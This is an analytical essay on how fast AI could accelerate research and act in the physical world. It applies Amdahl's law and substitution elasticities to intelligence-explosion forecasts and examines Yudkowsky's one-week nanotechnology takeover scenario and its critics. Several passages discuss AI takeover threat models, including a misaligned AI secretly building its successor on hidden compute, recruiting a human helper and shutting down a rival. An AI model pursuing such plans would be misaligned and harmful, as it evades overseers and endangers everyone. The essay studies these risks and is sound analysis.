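Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They judge that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to start one, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

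### Elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law takes the slow steps as given. In practice, a team can sometimes use more of one input to get by with less of another, for example by reasoning carefully about which experiment to run instead of running three. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of the slow input caps output no matter how much of the fast one is available.

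The standard formula combines a fast input F and a slow input S, where a is the weight of the fast one:

output = (a·F^θ + (1 − a)·S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ = 1 − 1/σ

Setting θ to −1, F to s and S to 1 turns this into 1/((1 − a) + a/s), which is Amdahl's law with a in place of p. Amdahl's law is therefore the case σ = 0.5, where the times of successive steps add up. At σ = 0, output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcer, just as a production line can run no faster than its slowest station.

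Demirer and colleagues estimate σ between AI and human effort at 0.25, halfway between those two cases. As a rough illustration, if 2.8 times the coding yields 1.3 times the releases, the formula with σ = 0.25 limits releases to about 1.33 times their original level, compared with 1.56 times under Amdahl's law. If that is right, faster coding has already produced most of the extra releases it can without changes to the human steps.

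*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies the same idea to research in general. In its model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget on many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Official statistics suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, and an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields estimated θ at about −1 for the typical field. With those values, making machines infinitely productive at everything they already do would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those machine tasks, and the rest still needed microscopes or particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

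Amdahl's law would put the first of these ceilings at 1.5 instead of 2.25. The higher figure assumes that when the machine tasks become free, Jones's laboratory spends the savings on people. It can then afford 1.5 times as much human work, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25. This is reasonable for a research budget, but more spending can't speed up a step that already takes the shortest time it can (its "crash duration", in Kelley and Walker's terms). For a plan that has to wait on such steps, 1.5 is the right ceiling.

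Jones also considers AI taking over tasks that people now do. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of those tasks, in addition to the ones machines already do, progress could be at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be at most 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at the ones it already did. Jones names pure mathematics and software design as fields where thinking may be nearly all of the work, so a superintelligence might speed them up enormously. That may well be true of software design, but the figures on releases suggest that getting software to users involves much besides thinking, at least while human organisations do the releasing.

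### Compute and experiments

In AI research, the dispute is mainly about researchers' thinking and the computing power ("compute") they use for experiments. It matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between these two inputs from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that wants the cheapest mix will use more compute per employee, and the size of that response gives σ.

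Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the first, the input is raw compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee, and the estimated σ was 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and thinking are good substitutes, and a vast number of AI researchers could make progress even with a fixed stock of chips.

The second version counts only experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking adds nothing unless the number of large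 experiments also grows.

The two versions give different results because they make different assumptions about which experiments are useful. If small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model, AI researchers can run many of them on the chips they have. If only large tests are informative, as the second version assumes, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and make the frontier model more efficient in the same proportion.

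The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

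In Whitfill and Wu's model, a value of σ below 1 nearly rules out a software-only explosion. It could then happen only if improvements got so much easier to find as algorithms got better that a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that AI might find better ways to do this.

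### How long one round of improvement takes

Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion could still happen despite tasks that resist automation, if AI automated both hardware and software research quickly enough. But they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress. They also say they "lack direct evidence" on how far steps that simply take time could hold AI research back. This last gap matters a lot here because it concerns the question closest to critical-path analysis.

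Their main example of such a step is the training run, which can take three months or more. Its length could be important because, by their estimate, AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half after full automation if there were no other bottlenecks. In that calculation, the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

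Seven of the nine doublings would therefore be quicker than a three-month training run. This is possible because one run could deliver more than one doubling, and developers can improve a finished model without training a new one. More efficient training could also shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues mention both kinds of workaround but say it's unclear how far they can go. For now, the year and a half is best read as an estimate that assumes training time doesn't slow progress.

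Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses this delay mathematically. He calls the time for one round of improvement the "generation time" and argues that it can't shrink towards zero. It ranges from decades for a new way of making chips, through months for a better initial training process, to seconds for a change to the software around a model. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor, progress speeds up for a while and then settles into steady exponential growth, which could still be very fast by human standards.

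Amdahl's law still limits each round. If a new model takes six months of research and then three months of training, p is 0.67 and faster research can speed up the round at most threefold. Research that shortens training may itself need experiments to check that it works.

As AI improves, p may rise. Tadepalli's model, published on 27 October 2026, allows for this. It treats research tasks as complements (σ = 0.61), but the share that only people can do keeps shrinking. An explosion then requires AI to become able to do more kinds of task quickly enough, and the compute it needs for each task to fall quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew on the range of published evidence, and in 80% of them the fall in compute per task was the weaker of the two.

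Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and adding either bottleneck could only make an explosion harder. In the model, an explosion means that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people, even if the acceleration is slow. The result therefore doesn't show whether an AI could gain a decisive lead before its developers noticed.

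Some delays in this field exist only because people want to check the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats human judgement as the part of a task that AI can't shorten, but excludes an agent that pursues its own goals, since it wouldn't need to learn what people want. A misaligned AI that was secretly building its successor wouldn't wait for a colleague's review, so the p of 0.36 from human software teams may be too low for it. It would have to do its own checking, though, or accept more mistakes. It would still need chips for the training run. If it used a run the company had approved, it would have to wait as long as the company did, and if it trained in secret on a small share of the chips, the same run would take longer.

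## Yudkowsky's one-week nanotechnology plan

Few arguments about AI takeover include estimates of how long their steps would take. An early exception is the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The chapter describes how a very fast AI might obtain molecular nanotechnology in about a week. By this, Yudkowsky meant machinery that can build things with molecular precision and copy itself. The AI starts with no equipment of its own, so it depends on a commercial laboratory and a human helper.

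Yudkowsky was answering an objection, similar to Amdahl's law, that a fast mind is no great threat because it can change the world only as fast as its machines or human helpers can move. He replied that no law of nature makes physical actions take seconds. Molecules interact in about a trillionth of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular arms that would make more than a million movements a second. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine all of humanity shut in a box, able to affect the outside world only through the slow tentacles of aliens. People in that position, he argued, would put their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to replace the tentacles with something faster.

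Yudkowsky's plan aims to give the AI what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools for acting quickly in the physical world. The AI accepts a few slow steps at the start so that later physical steps take very little time. Once it has this infrastructure, he argued, events happen on the AI's timescale instead of a human one.

### The steps and their stated times

The week begins once the AI can design proteins that do particular jobs, so it doesn't include any time the AI spends acquiring that ability.

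| Step | Starts after | Stated time | What sets its duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the molecules | nothing | none | thinking and computation |
| Production and delivery by a laboratory | design | 72 hours | laboratory work and transport |
| Recruitment of a human helper | nothing | none | another person's replies |
| Assembly of a first, crude machine | delivery and recruitment | none | chemistry |
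| Repeated building of better machines | the first machine | none | physical work, repeated an unknown number of times |
| Whole plan | | about a week | |

Yudkowsky gave a time for only one of the five steps, and it is a favourable one, since he wrote that *some* laboratories boasted of a 72-hour turnaround. Recruitment can happen while the laboratory works, so it probably has some slack. Design takes almost no time if the AI is fast enough. That leaves about four days for the chemistry and for getting from a crude machine to full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not estimate how many generations of machine this would take, or how long each would need.

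Yudkowsky estimated that an AI thinking a million times faster than a human would experience 19,500 subjective years in one week of physical time. (A million weeks is closer to 19,200 years, and his figure is consistent with rounding a year down to 31 million seconds.) The AI would be waiting for the laboratory for about 8,200 of those years, which it could use to plan the later steps or look for a better plan.

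Yudkowsky based the millionfold figure on what physics permits. Signals in the brain travel at 150 metres a second at most, and each operation at a synapse uses over a million times the theoretical minimum energy, so he concluded that a brain could in principle run a million times faster. He did not claim that any particular AI would reach that speed, and today's strongest models are far below it.

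### How much of the work would have to be thinking

The inverted form of Amdahl's law gives a very high p for finishing in a week, though how high depends on the human baseline. If the baseline is thirty years, or about 1,565 weeks, r is 1/1,565, or 0.00064. With s at a million, p must then be at least 99.94%. A baseline of five years, or 261 weeks, gives a p of 99.6%.

| Human baseline | Implied p at s = 1,000,000 | Lowest s that leaves three days for the laboratory |
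| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 98.1% | 91 |
| 5 years | 99.6% | 456 |
| 10 years | 99.8% | 912 |
| 30 years | 99.94% | 2,739 |
| 100 years | 99.98% | 9,131 |

The figures in the second column depend almost entirely on the baseline, so they are less damaging to Yudkowsky's plan than they look. In every row, the plan leaves just under a week for waiting on physical steps, because the AI would need only about 16 minutes to do thirty years of human thinking and less than an hour to do a century of it. A required p of 99.94% therefore means only that all the waits on the plan's critical path must fit into seven days.

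How believable the one-week figure is depends partly on how long the project would take people. A project that would take them a year probably needs few experiments and few new tools, so a week of waiting might be just enough. A project that would take them 30 years probably involves a lot of building and testing, and it is much harder to believe that all but a week of it is thinking. Critics who expect a long human project therefore have a better reason to reject the one-week figure than critics who expect a short one.

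The last column of the table gives the speed the plan would need if all the time not spent on the laboratory order went to thinking. This assumption is very generous to the plan, since it leaves no time for chemistry or construction. Even then, an AI facing 30 years of human work would have to think about 2,700 times faster than people. A millionfold speedup is far more than the plan requires, but today's speeds are far too low. At 50 times human speed, 30 years of pure thought takes 219 days, and five years takes more than a month. Yudkowsky clearly had in mind a system that is smarter as well as faster, which might reach the same answers with much less thought than the human baseline assumes.

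Nobody knows the right baseline, because nobody has completed the project. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by a charity evaluator, found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible and little explicit academic attention to it, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. Because so few people have worked on the problem directly, the lack of results so far is weak evidence for a long baseline.

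The estimate of how long humans would take also depends on when the count starts. Yudkowsky's week starts with the ability to design proteins that perform chosen functions in a complex chemical system. That is harder than predicting the shape of a given protein, which is where AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, made a breakthrough in 2020. The human count therefore may not start with AlphaFold 2. If it does, almost six years have passed without producing molecular nanotechnology, and a five-year baseline is already too short.

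### Failed orders and slow generations

A plan that includes a three-day delivery leaves little time in a week for mistakes. Suppose the plan takes seven days if everything works the first time, and each failed design adds another three-day laboratory cycle. One failure would then delay the finish to day 10, ten failures to day 37, and a hundred to day 307. If each design independently had a one in ten chance of working, the AI would have a one in ten chance of finishing within the week. On average, it would fail nine times and need 34 days.

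Even with those delays, the plan would be fast by human standards. Ten months is 36 times faster than 30 years, which implies a p of 97.2%. Showing that the first hundred designs would fail would refute the one-week figure, but not the claim that an AI could do this alarmingly quickly. The extra months would, however, give laboratories, suppliers and the human helper many more chances to notice something odd.

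The AI could also order many designs at once. Yudkowsky's version allows several designs and several laboratories, so a hundred variants might take no longer than one. Parallel orders help when the AI can list the likely answers beforehand, but they help much less when each result determines what to try next, because ten rounds of learning take 30 days however many designs are in each round. People disagree about how many such rounds a very good thinker could avoid, in nanotechnology and well beyond it.

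The last step in the plan, repeatedly building better machines, matters even more. Four days would give ten generations about ten hours each, or a hundred generations less than an hour each. These times are not absurd for molecular machinery. Fast-growing bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that kinesins, the proteins that haul cargo inside cells, take up to 200 steps a second. But bacteria copy a design that already works, while each generation of machines in the plan would have to build something better than itself, and nobody has measured how long that takes.

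The plan may rely on the generations getting faster. If the first took two days and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into four days, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4. If each took two days, only two would fit. Yudkowsky said that smaller and more precise machines work faster, which is a reason to expect some acceleration. But if a generation fails and the existing machines cannot repair it, the AI has to go back to the laboratory and wait another three days.

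In a second example in Yudkowsky's chapter, one AI becomes able to design proteins three days before a rival, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and then uses its fast machines to shut down the rival's work. The example assumes that the shutdown takes less than six hours and that the leader never has to repeat a laboratory order that the rival gets right. One such repeat would delay the leader by 12 times its lead. Two AIs with almost equal abilities could therefore finish in either order, depending on whose first batch happened to work.

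### A later version without a calendar

Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above human level, would kill everyone. The opening steps are much the same as in 2008, but the end product is now microscopic machinery made of diamond-like material, which spreads unnoticed and then acts everywhere at the same time. He said that fewer critics doubted the protein-folding step after AlphaFold 2.

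The 2022 version gives no durations. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second", which describes how close together the deaths would be, not how long the preparation would take. If the AI could keep the preparation secret, its length might not matter much. A critic of this version therefore has to show that the plan would fail or that people would discover it in time, rather than only that it would take longer than a week.

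He called the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this well. A lower limit on ability is an upper limit on time, because a smarter planner might find a quicker way but would never need a slower one. That inference holds only if the plan would work as described, and its critics deny this. (What a model of this kind can prove about a smarter adversary is a question for later.)

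### The argument from decades of development

About a week after *AGI Ruin* appeared, a blogger replied in *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* The blogger notes that Yudkowsky gave no explicit timeline but implied that events would move too quickly for people to stop them. The blogger calls this unrealistic because new technologies have taken decades to develop and factories have to retool before they can make new things, and expects the process to take at least 30 years.

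This objection is strong against a plan with one delivery. A new kind of machine usually needs parts that nobody sells, so its developers must first make the tools that make the parts. Each tool may need its own design, delivery, installation and testing, and if a fault is found late, the developers may have to return to an earlier stage. The step "build better machines" in Yudkowsky's plan could easily stand for dozens of such projects.

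Past decades are a poor measure of how long an AI would take, though. Some of that time went on human thinking, some went on raising money, and some passed with little work done because few people were interested. One reader discussing these arguments agreed that an AGI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but was unsure whether it would have to be as slow as people are. An AI could run more tests at once, learn more from each one and start the next without waiting for a committee to meet.

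A duration between one week and 30 years is more plausible than either figure. If a tenth of a 30-year project consisted of waits that no planner could shorten, the project would take at least three years. If only 1% did, the minimum would be about 110 days. The plan could finish in a week only if such waits made up no more than 0.064% of the 30 years. It seems fairly plausible that a brilliant planner could save 90% of the time and implausible that one could save 99.94%, but the evidence from human projects doesn't rule out either.

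The retooling objection is weaker against this plan, because Yudkowsky designed it to work without factories. The AI buys what laboratories already sell, and after that its machines make their own successors. This removes the retooling step instead of speeding it up. But if making the first machine requires even one specialised instrument that nobody sells, the retooling problem returns.

### Hanson on who supplies the factory

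The economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea of a self-sufficient nanotechnology project during a long debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book. In *Whither Manufacturing?* (2 December 2008), Hanson asked whether manufacturing would follow computing, where cheap general-purpose machines ended up on every desk. Most goods today come from large, specialised plants that buy from other specialised plants. A general-purpose machine tends to make each thing less efficiently than a plant built for it.

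In "Dreams of Autarky", another piece in the debate, Hanson argued that futurists routinely expect new technologies to depend less on the wider economy than they turn out to. If he is right, an AI's first molecular machines would be slow and unreliable at most tasks, and would depend on outsiders for materials, energy, instruments and repairs. Each of these would add a supplier with its own delivery times. The AI would also have to pay them, and the economy around it would partly determine how fast it could grow.

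Yudkowsky had already answered this in *Total Nano Domination*, an earlier post in the same debate. He argued that nanotechnology could plausibly automate much of the manufacturing in its own supply chain, so a group that already had it might not need inputs from the rest of the economy. In his 2008 chapter, he similarly argued that atoms of the same kind are identical and plentiful, so they provide a ready supply of precise parts.

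This is a good answer for a mature technology, but it starts from "if you already have nanotech", and the one-week plan is about getting it. During that week the AI has only crude machines, which are the most likely to need outside help. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest for the stage where the plan has no stated times. Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't establish a minimum duration, because Hanson doesn't say how many outside inputs the first machines would need or how long each would take to arrive.

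In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson agrees that physical law allows a full nanotechnology manufacturing capacity, with vastly better abilities and costs than today's. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how to get there and how much help an AI would need along the way.

### Diamondoid machines and the defence from possibility

The most detailed technical criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In "*Diamondoid bacteria*" nanobots, titotal (2023) examined the diamond-like machines of the 2022 version. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, helped with the experimental side. Proponents hoped to build such machines by mechanosynthesis, which means placing atoms or small groups of atoms one after another with a tiny tool. After reviewing the research's progress, its problems and how much machine learning might speed it up in the near term, titotal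 doubted that an AGI could invent the technology quickly.

This criticism applies mainly to the last step of the plan. The first machines in the 2008 scenario are "wet", meaning they work in water like the machinery of living cells. Diamond-like machines are "dry" and would work in the open air. Living cells show that wet machinery is possible and can be fast, but there is no biological example of wet machinery building a dry factory. Proponents who cite bacteria to show that the early steps could be quick therefore need other evidence for the later ones.

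The research record also suggests a need for physical tests. If skilled people struggled to control where atoms went, some of the difficulty probably lay in how real tools and surfaces behave, which an AI would also have to discover. But the field was tiny, and its slow progress may reflect its budget as much as the difficulty of the problem. titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations but claims no specific expertise in this area, warned readers not to expect perfect accuracy.

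One critic called the essay broadly a non sequitur, arguing that its evidence did not bear on the real disagreement. titotal replied in the comments that the essay was about one method Yudkowsky had proposed and contained no claim to debunk AI risk as a whole. In titotal's view, someone could consider the state of the research irrelevant only if they thought it had no bearing on whether the method was feasible.

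Defenders of the scenario say that something stronger than biology can exist, that a very capable AI could find a way to build it, and that the particular route is only an example. Yudkowsky said much the same from the beginning. He wrote in 2008 that the plan was only what he himself had thought of, that an AI with thousands of subjective years might find a better one, and that it would choose another path if one were blocked. He also warned readers about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more likely when it has more detail, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

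That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks blocking this one route would make people safe. It also means that the one-week figure can't be used as a general estimate of how fast an AI could act, because it comes from a particular laboratory turnaround time and a particular guess about the steps after it. Another route would have its own deliveries and tests, and might take a day or several years.

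## Whether more thinking can replace physical experiments

The one-week plan left time for hardly any failed laboratory orders, so the number of tests it needed mattered at least as much as how long each one took. A fast-thinking AI can't speed up a chemical reaction, but it may choose its tests well enough to need far fewer than people would.

### Rounds and the time per round

Some tests can run side by side, while others have to wait for an earlier result. If a round is a batch of tests that run at the same time, then

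experimental time = number of successive rounds × time per round

Suppose each trial has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, and one success is enough. Running one trial at a time takes 20 rounds on average. With ten trials in each round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the average falls to about 2.5 rounds. If more careful thought about design raises each trial's chance of success to 20%, the average falls to 5 rounds with one trial at a time and about 1.1 with ten.

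| Trials in each round | Average rounds at a 5% chance | Average rounds at a 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

A plan that needs any test needs at least one round of testing. If a round takes three days, better design cuts the time for a planner with ten parallel trials from 7.5 days to 3.4. After that, only a faster test or a plan without tests could save much more.

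Suppose instead that a project has ten stages, and nobody can design one stage until the previous one works. With ten trials in each round, the project needs about 25 rounds on average if each trial has a 5% chance of success, and about 11 if each has a 20% chance. Even with unlimited parallel trials, it would need at least ten rounds.

The assumption that trials are independent is also generous, because designs from one planner tend to rest on the same beliefs. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared belief is wrong and every design fails, and that otherwise each design has a 40% chance of working. Each design still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one in a batch of ten works is only about 50%, compared with 89% if the designs were independent.

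An AI can exceed the speedup limit set by Amdahl's law if it needs fewer rounds of testing than humans do. Suppose a human team spends a week thinking and a week testing in each of 20 rounds, or 40 weeks in all. Thinking takes half of that time (p = 0.5), so an AI that ran the same 20 rounds would still need at least 20 weeks for the tests, which limits its speedup to 2. If it needed only five rounds, it could finish in as little as five weeks, eight times as fast as the team.

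### Six ways round an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could replace a lot of physical experimentation with thinking. They make the case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede the point behind Amdahl's law. In their example, a grocery trip takes three hours, with two spent riding a horse to and from the store and one spent inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. They accept that even a civilisation of brilliant, fast minds would similarly have to wait for results sometimes.

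They then argue that thinking can often take the place of testing, and list six ways to do it.

| Method | Effect | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinterpret old data | Fewer rounds | Whether past observations contain the answer |
| Find a quicker test that is about as reliable | Shorter rounds | Whether such a test exists |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Shorter rounds | Whether their errors cancel out |
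| Answer several questions with one complicated test | Fewer rounds | Whether the planner can untangle the results |
| Build faster apparatus | Shorter rounds later | How long the apparatus takes to build |
| Build something that works under any of the likely guesses | Fewer rounds | Whether the truth is among the guesses |

Good scientists already do all six, so the list is believable. How much time each would save depends on the case. Suppose a planner could spend 12 days building apparatus that cuts each round from three days to one. Building it would shorten a ten-round project from 30 days to 22, but lengthen a four-round project from 12 days to 16.

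The last method in the table is the most ambitious because it skips the tests entirely. It fails when the problem is something nobody thought of. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay by the science writer Niko McCarty, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After investigating for six months, his group found that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A better thinker might have found the cause sooner, but probably wouldn't have included the gasket in its ten best guesses beforehand.

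Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers often release something that half works and then fix it, because changes are easy to make. Engineers put far more thought into a probe because launching another one would cost so much. This is a good reason to think that people usually run more tests than they strictly need, since a test often takes them less effort than the thinking that would replace it. An AI that could think quickly and easily would think more and test less. But engineers test a probe's parts on the ground before launch, so even a probe that works the first time has relied on tests.

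### The Human Genome Project and general relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of a human's DNA, to show what happens when intelligent people keep working on a bottleneck. By their account, people expected the project to take 15 years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment.

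The project finished in 13 years instead of 15, a speedup of only 1.15 times, but the pace of work increased much more within the project. If researchers mapped more than half of the genome in the last two years and less than half in the first 11, they were working at least 5.5 times as fast at the end. That is good evidence that people can shorten the time per round. But the project had to wait for the improved methods, which arrived late. A faster thinker might have designed the equipment sooner, but somebody would still have had to build it and check that it worked.

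The project was also unusually well suited to parallel work. Laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time, and the scientists knew what a finished result would look like, whereas inventing a new machine offers neither advantage.

Over longer periods, better tools can change a field completely. McCarty notes that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Someone who assumed 1990 methods would not have predicted this, which is a reason to be careful about calling any experimental step irreducible. But the fall took 20 years, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could do in weeks.

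Their example of a test that scientists could have done without is the test of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. (Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. Eight years fits a count from 1911, when he published an early prediction that starlight would bend near the Sun by about half the amount he later settled on.) They think the wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse that it was right. They add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day, using clocks on satellites.

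They are right that old observations contained much of the answer. Einstein's correction of his own 1911 figure also supports them, since he made it by thinking rather than by measuring starlight. But the same peculiarity in Mercury's orbit had already misled Urbain Le Verrier, who proposed in 1859 that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury. The same kind of reasoning had led him to Neptune, and his proposal fitted the data, but astronomers searched for the planet for decades without finding it. We can't learn from one famous success how often a theory that fits old data turns out to be wrong. And the one-day test is quick only for people who have already spent years learning to launch satellites.

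Orbits are also much easier to predict than living things. McCarty points out that biologists can't reliably predict, without trying it, whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene. This suggests that existing data may not contain the answer, though it doesn't show that no thinker could predict it.

### Amodei's tenfold estimate

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, so the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten years.

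For a tenfold speedup, r is 0.1. The inverted form of Amdahl's law then gives a p of 0.9 if the AI thinks infinitely fast and 0.91 if s is 100. If s is only 10, the bottom of Amodei's range, p is 1.0, which would leave no time for waiting. His estimate can still hold at that speed because he also expects the AI to choose experiments better and run many of them in parallel.

Amodei gives several reasons why the outside world would limit even a very intelligent system. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power would let us predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and people's decisions cause further delays, and the laws of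 physics set absolute limits. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, such as by replacing animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

He argues from past discoveries that the speedup would still be large. The same few researchers often made several of them, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could also have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The bottleneck was an idea, so a better thinker might have saved most of the wait. As with the four historical projects, though, these examples come to mind because they worked, so they may not be representative.

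Amodei is very sceptical that an AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which would be at least as fast a rate. These views are consistent if the limit is a fixed delay rather than a fixed share of the work. He thinks that experiments take a certain time and need a certain "irreducible" number of repetitions, but that a great many lines of research could run in parallel. This is Gustafson's point about larger computers. For a takeover plan that needs one particular device, the delay matters more than total progress. A p of 0.9 therefore represents his view only roughly. His view also concerns an AI that works openly and obeys the law rather than a hostile one.

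A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that AI would speed up the experiments too. It expects nanotechnology to arrive fairly quickly if physics permits it, and then to remove the limit on the speed of experiments. It adds that even without nanotechnology, human-like robots could do experiments at least ten times as fast as people. The nanotechnology argument assumes the result that the one-week plan was meant to reach. The robot argument is more useful, but robots would speed up only the handling. If a culture has to grow for 20 hours, a robot that prepares it in a minute instead of an hour saves less than 5% of the round.

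### A thinker in a sealed room

Some of the scepticism about fast thinkers seems to come from imagining them cut off from the world. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern examines a Japanese cartoon's sealed chamber, in which a year passes for every day outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it, partly because of Amdahl's law. Google could send its programmers in and get a year's worth of software back the next day, but people would still have to review it, test it and deliver it to customers.

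Gwern then argues that an AI, or a human mind running on a computer, would escape most of the chamber's disadvantages. It could communicate with the outside world while it worked and switch to another task when it had to wait. It would rely on ordinary power stations and chip factories instead of bringing its own supplies. It could use resources that a person in the chamber lacks, and it wouldn't age.

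More frequent communication allows many more rounds of testing in a week. Suppose a project needs 20 successive tests of an hour each. The people in the chamber learn results only when the door opens each day, so they need about 20 days. An AI connected to the laboratory can order each test as soon as the previous one ends, so it needs about 20 hours. Gwern is therefore right that the chamber is a poor model of a connected AI. But faster thinking doesn't shorten those 20 hours, which an AI running at 365 times human speed would experience as about ten months.

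### Protein structures and new drugs

AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, is probably the clearest case of computation replacing a laboratory step. Researchers who need a protein's shape can now often start from a prediction instead of first determining the shape by experiment. The program learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out, so it is also an example of getting more from old data.

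Scientists who design a protein on a computer still have to make it and test it. McCarty explains that they have to order DNA that encodes the protein, put the DNA into living cells and collect what the cells produce. Copying DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Faster-growing bacteria, or methods that need no living cells, might save a day or two. Better predictions could also reduce the number of rounds of testing, because fewer candidates would fail. But a protein with the right shape can still do its job badly, and usually only a test will reveal that.

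Drug development is similar. Rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease, is one of the most advanced drugs designed with AI. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the drug's target in the body to having a candidate compound. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years, so this stage was two to three times as fast.

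That comparison needs some caution because the 18 months is the industry's own figure, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* points out. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a criticism of the widely quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed compound, which left out the time spent developing the model. The 18-month total is also evidence only of faster design, since it doesn't show whether the developers needed fewer rounds of making and testing compounds or just finished each round sooner.

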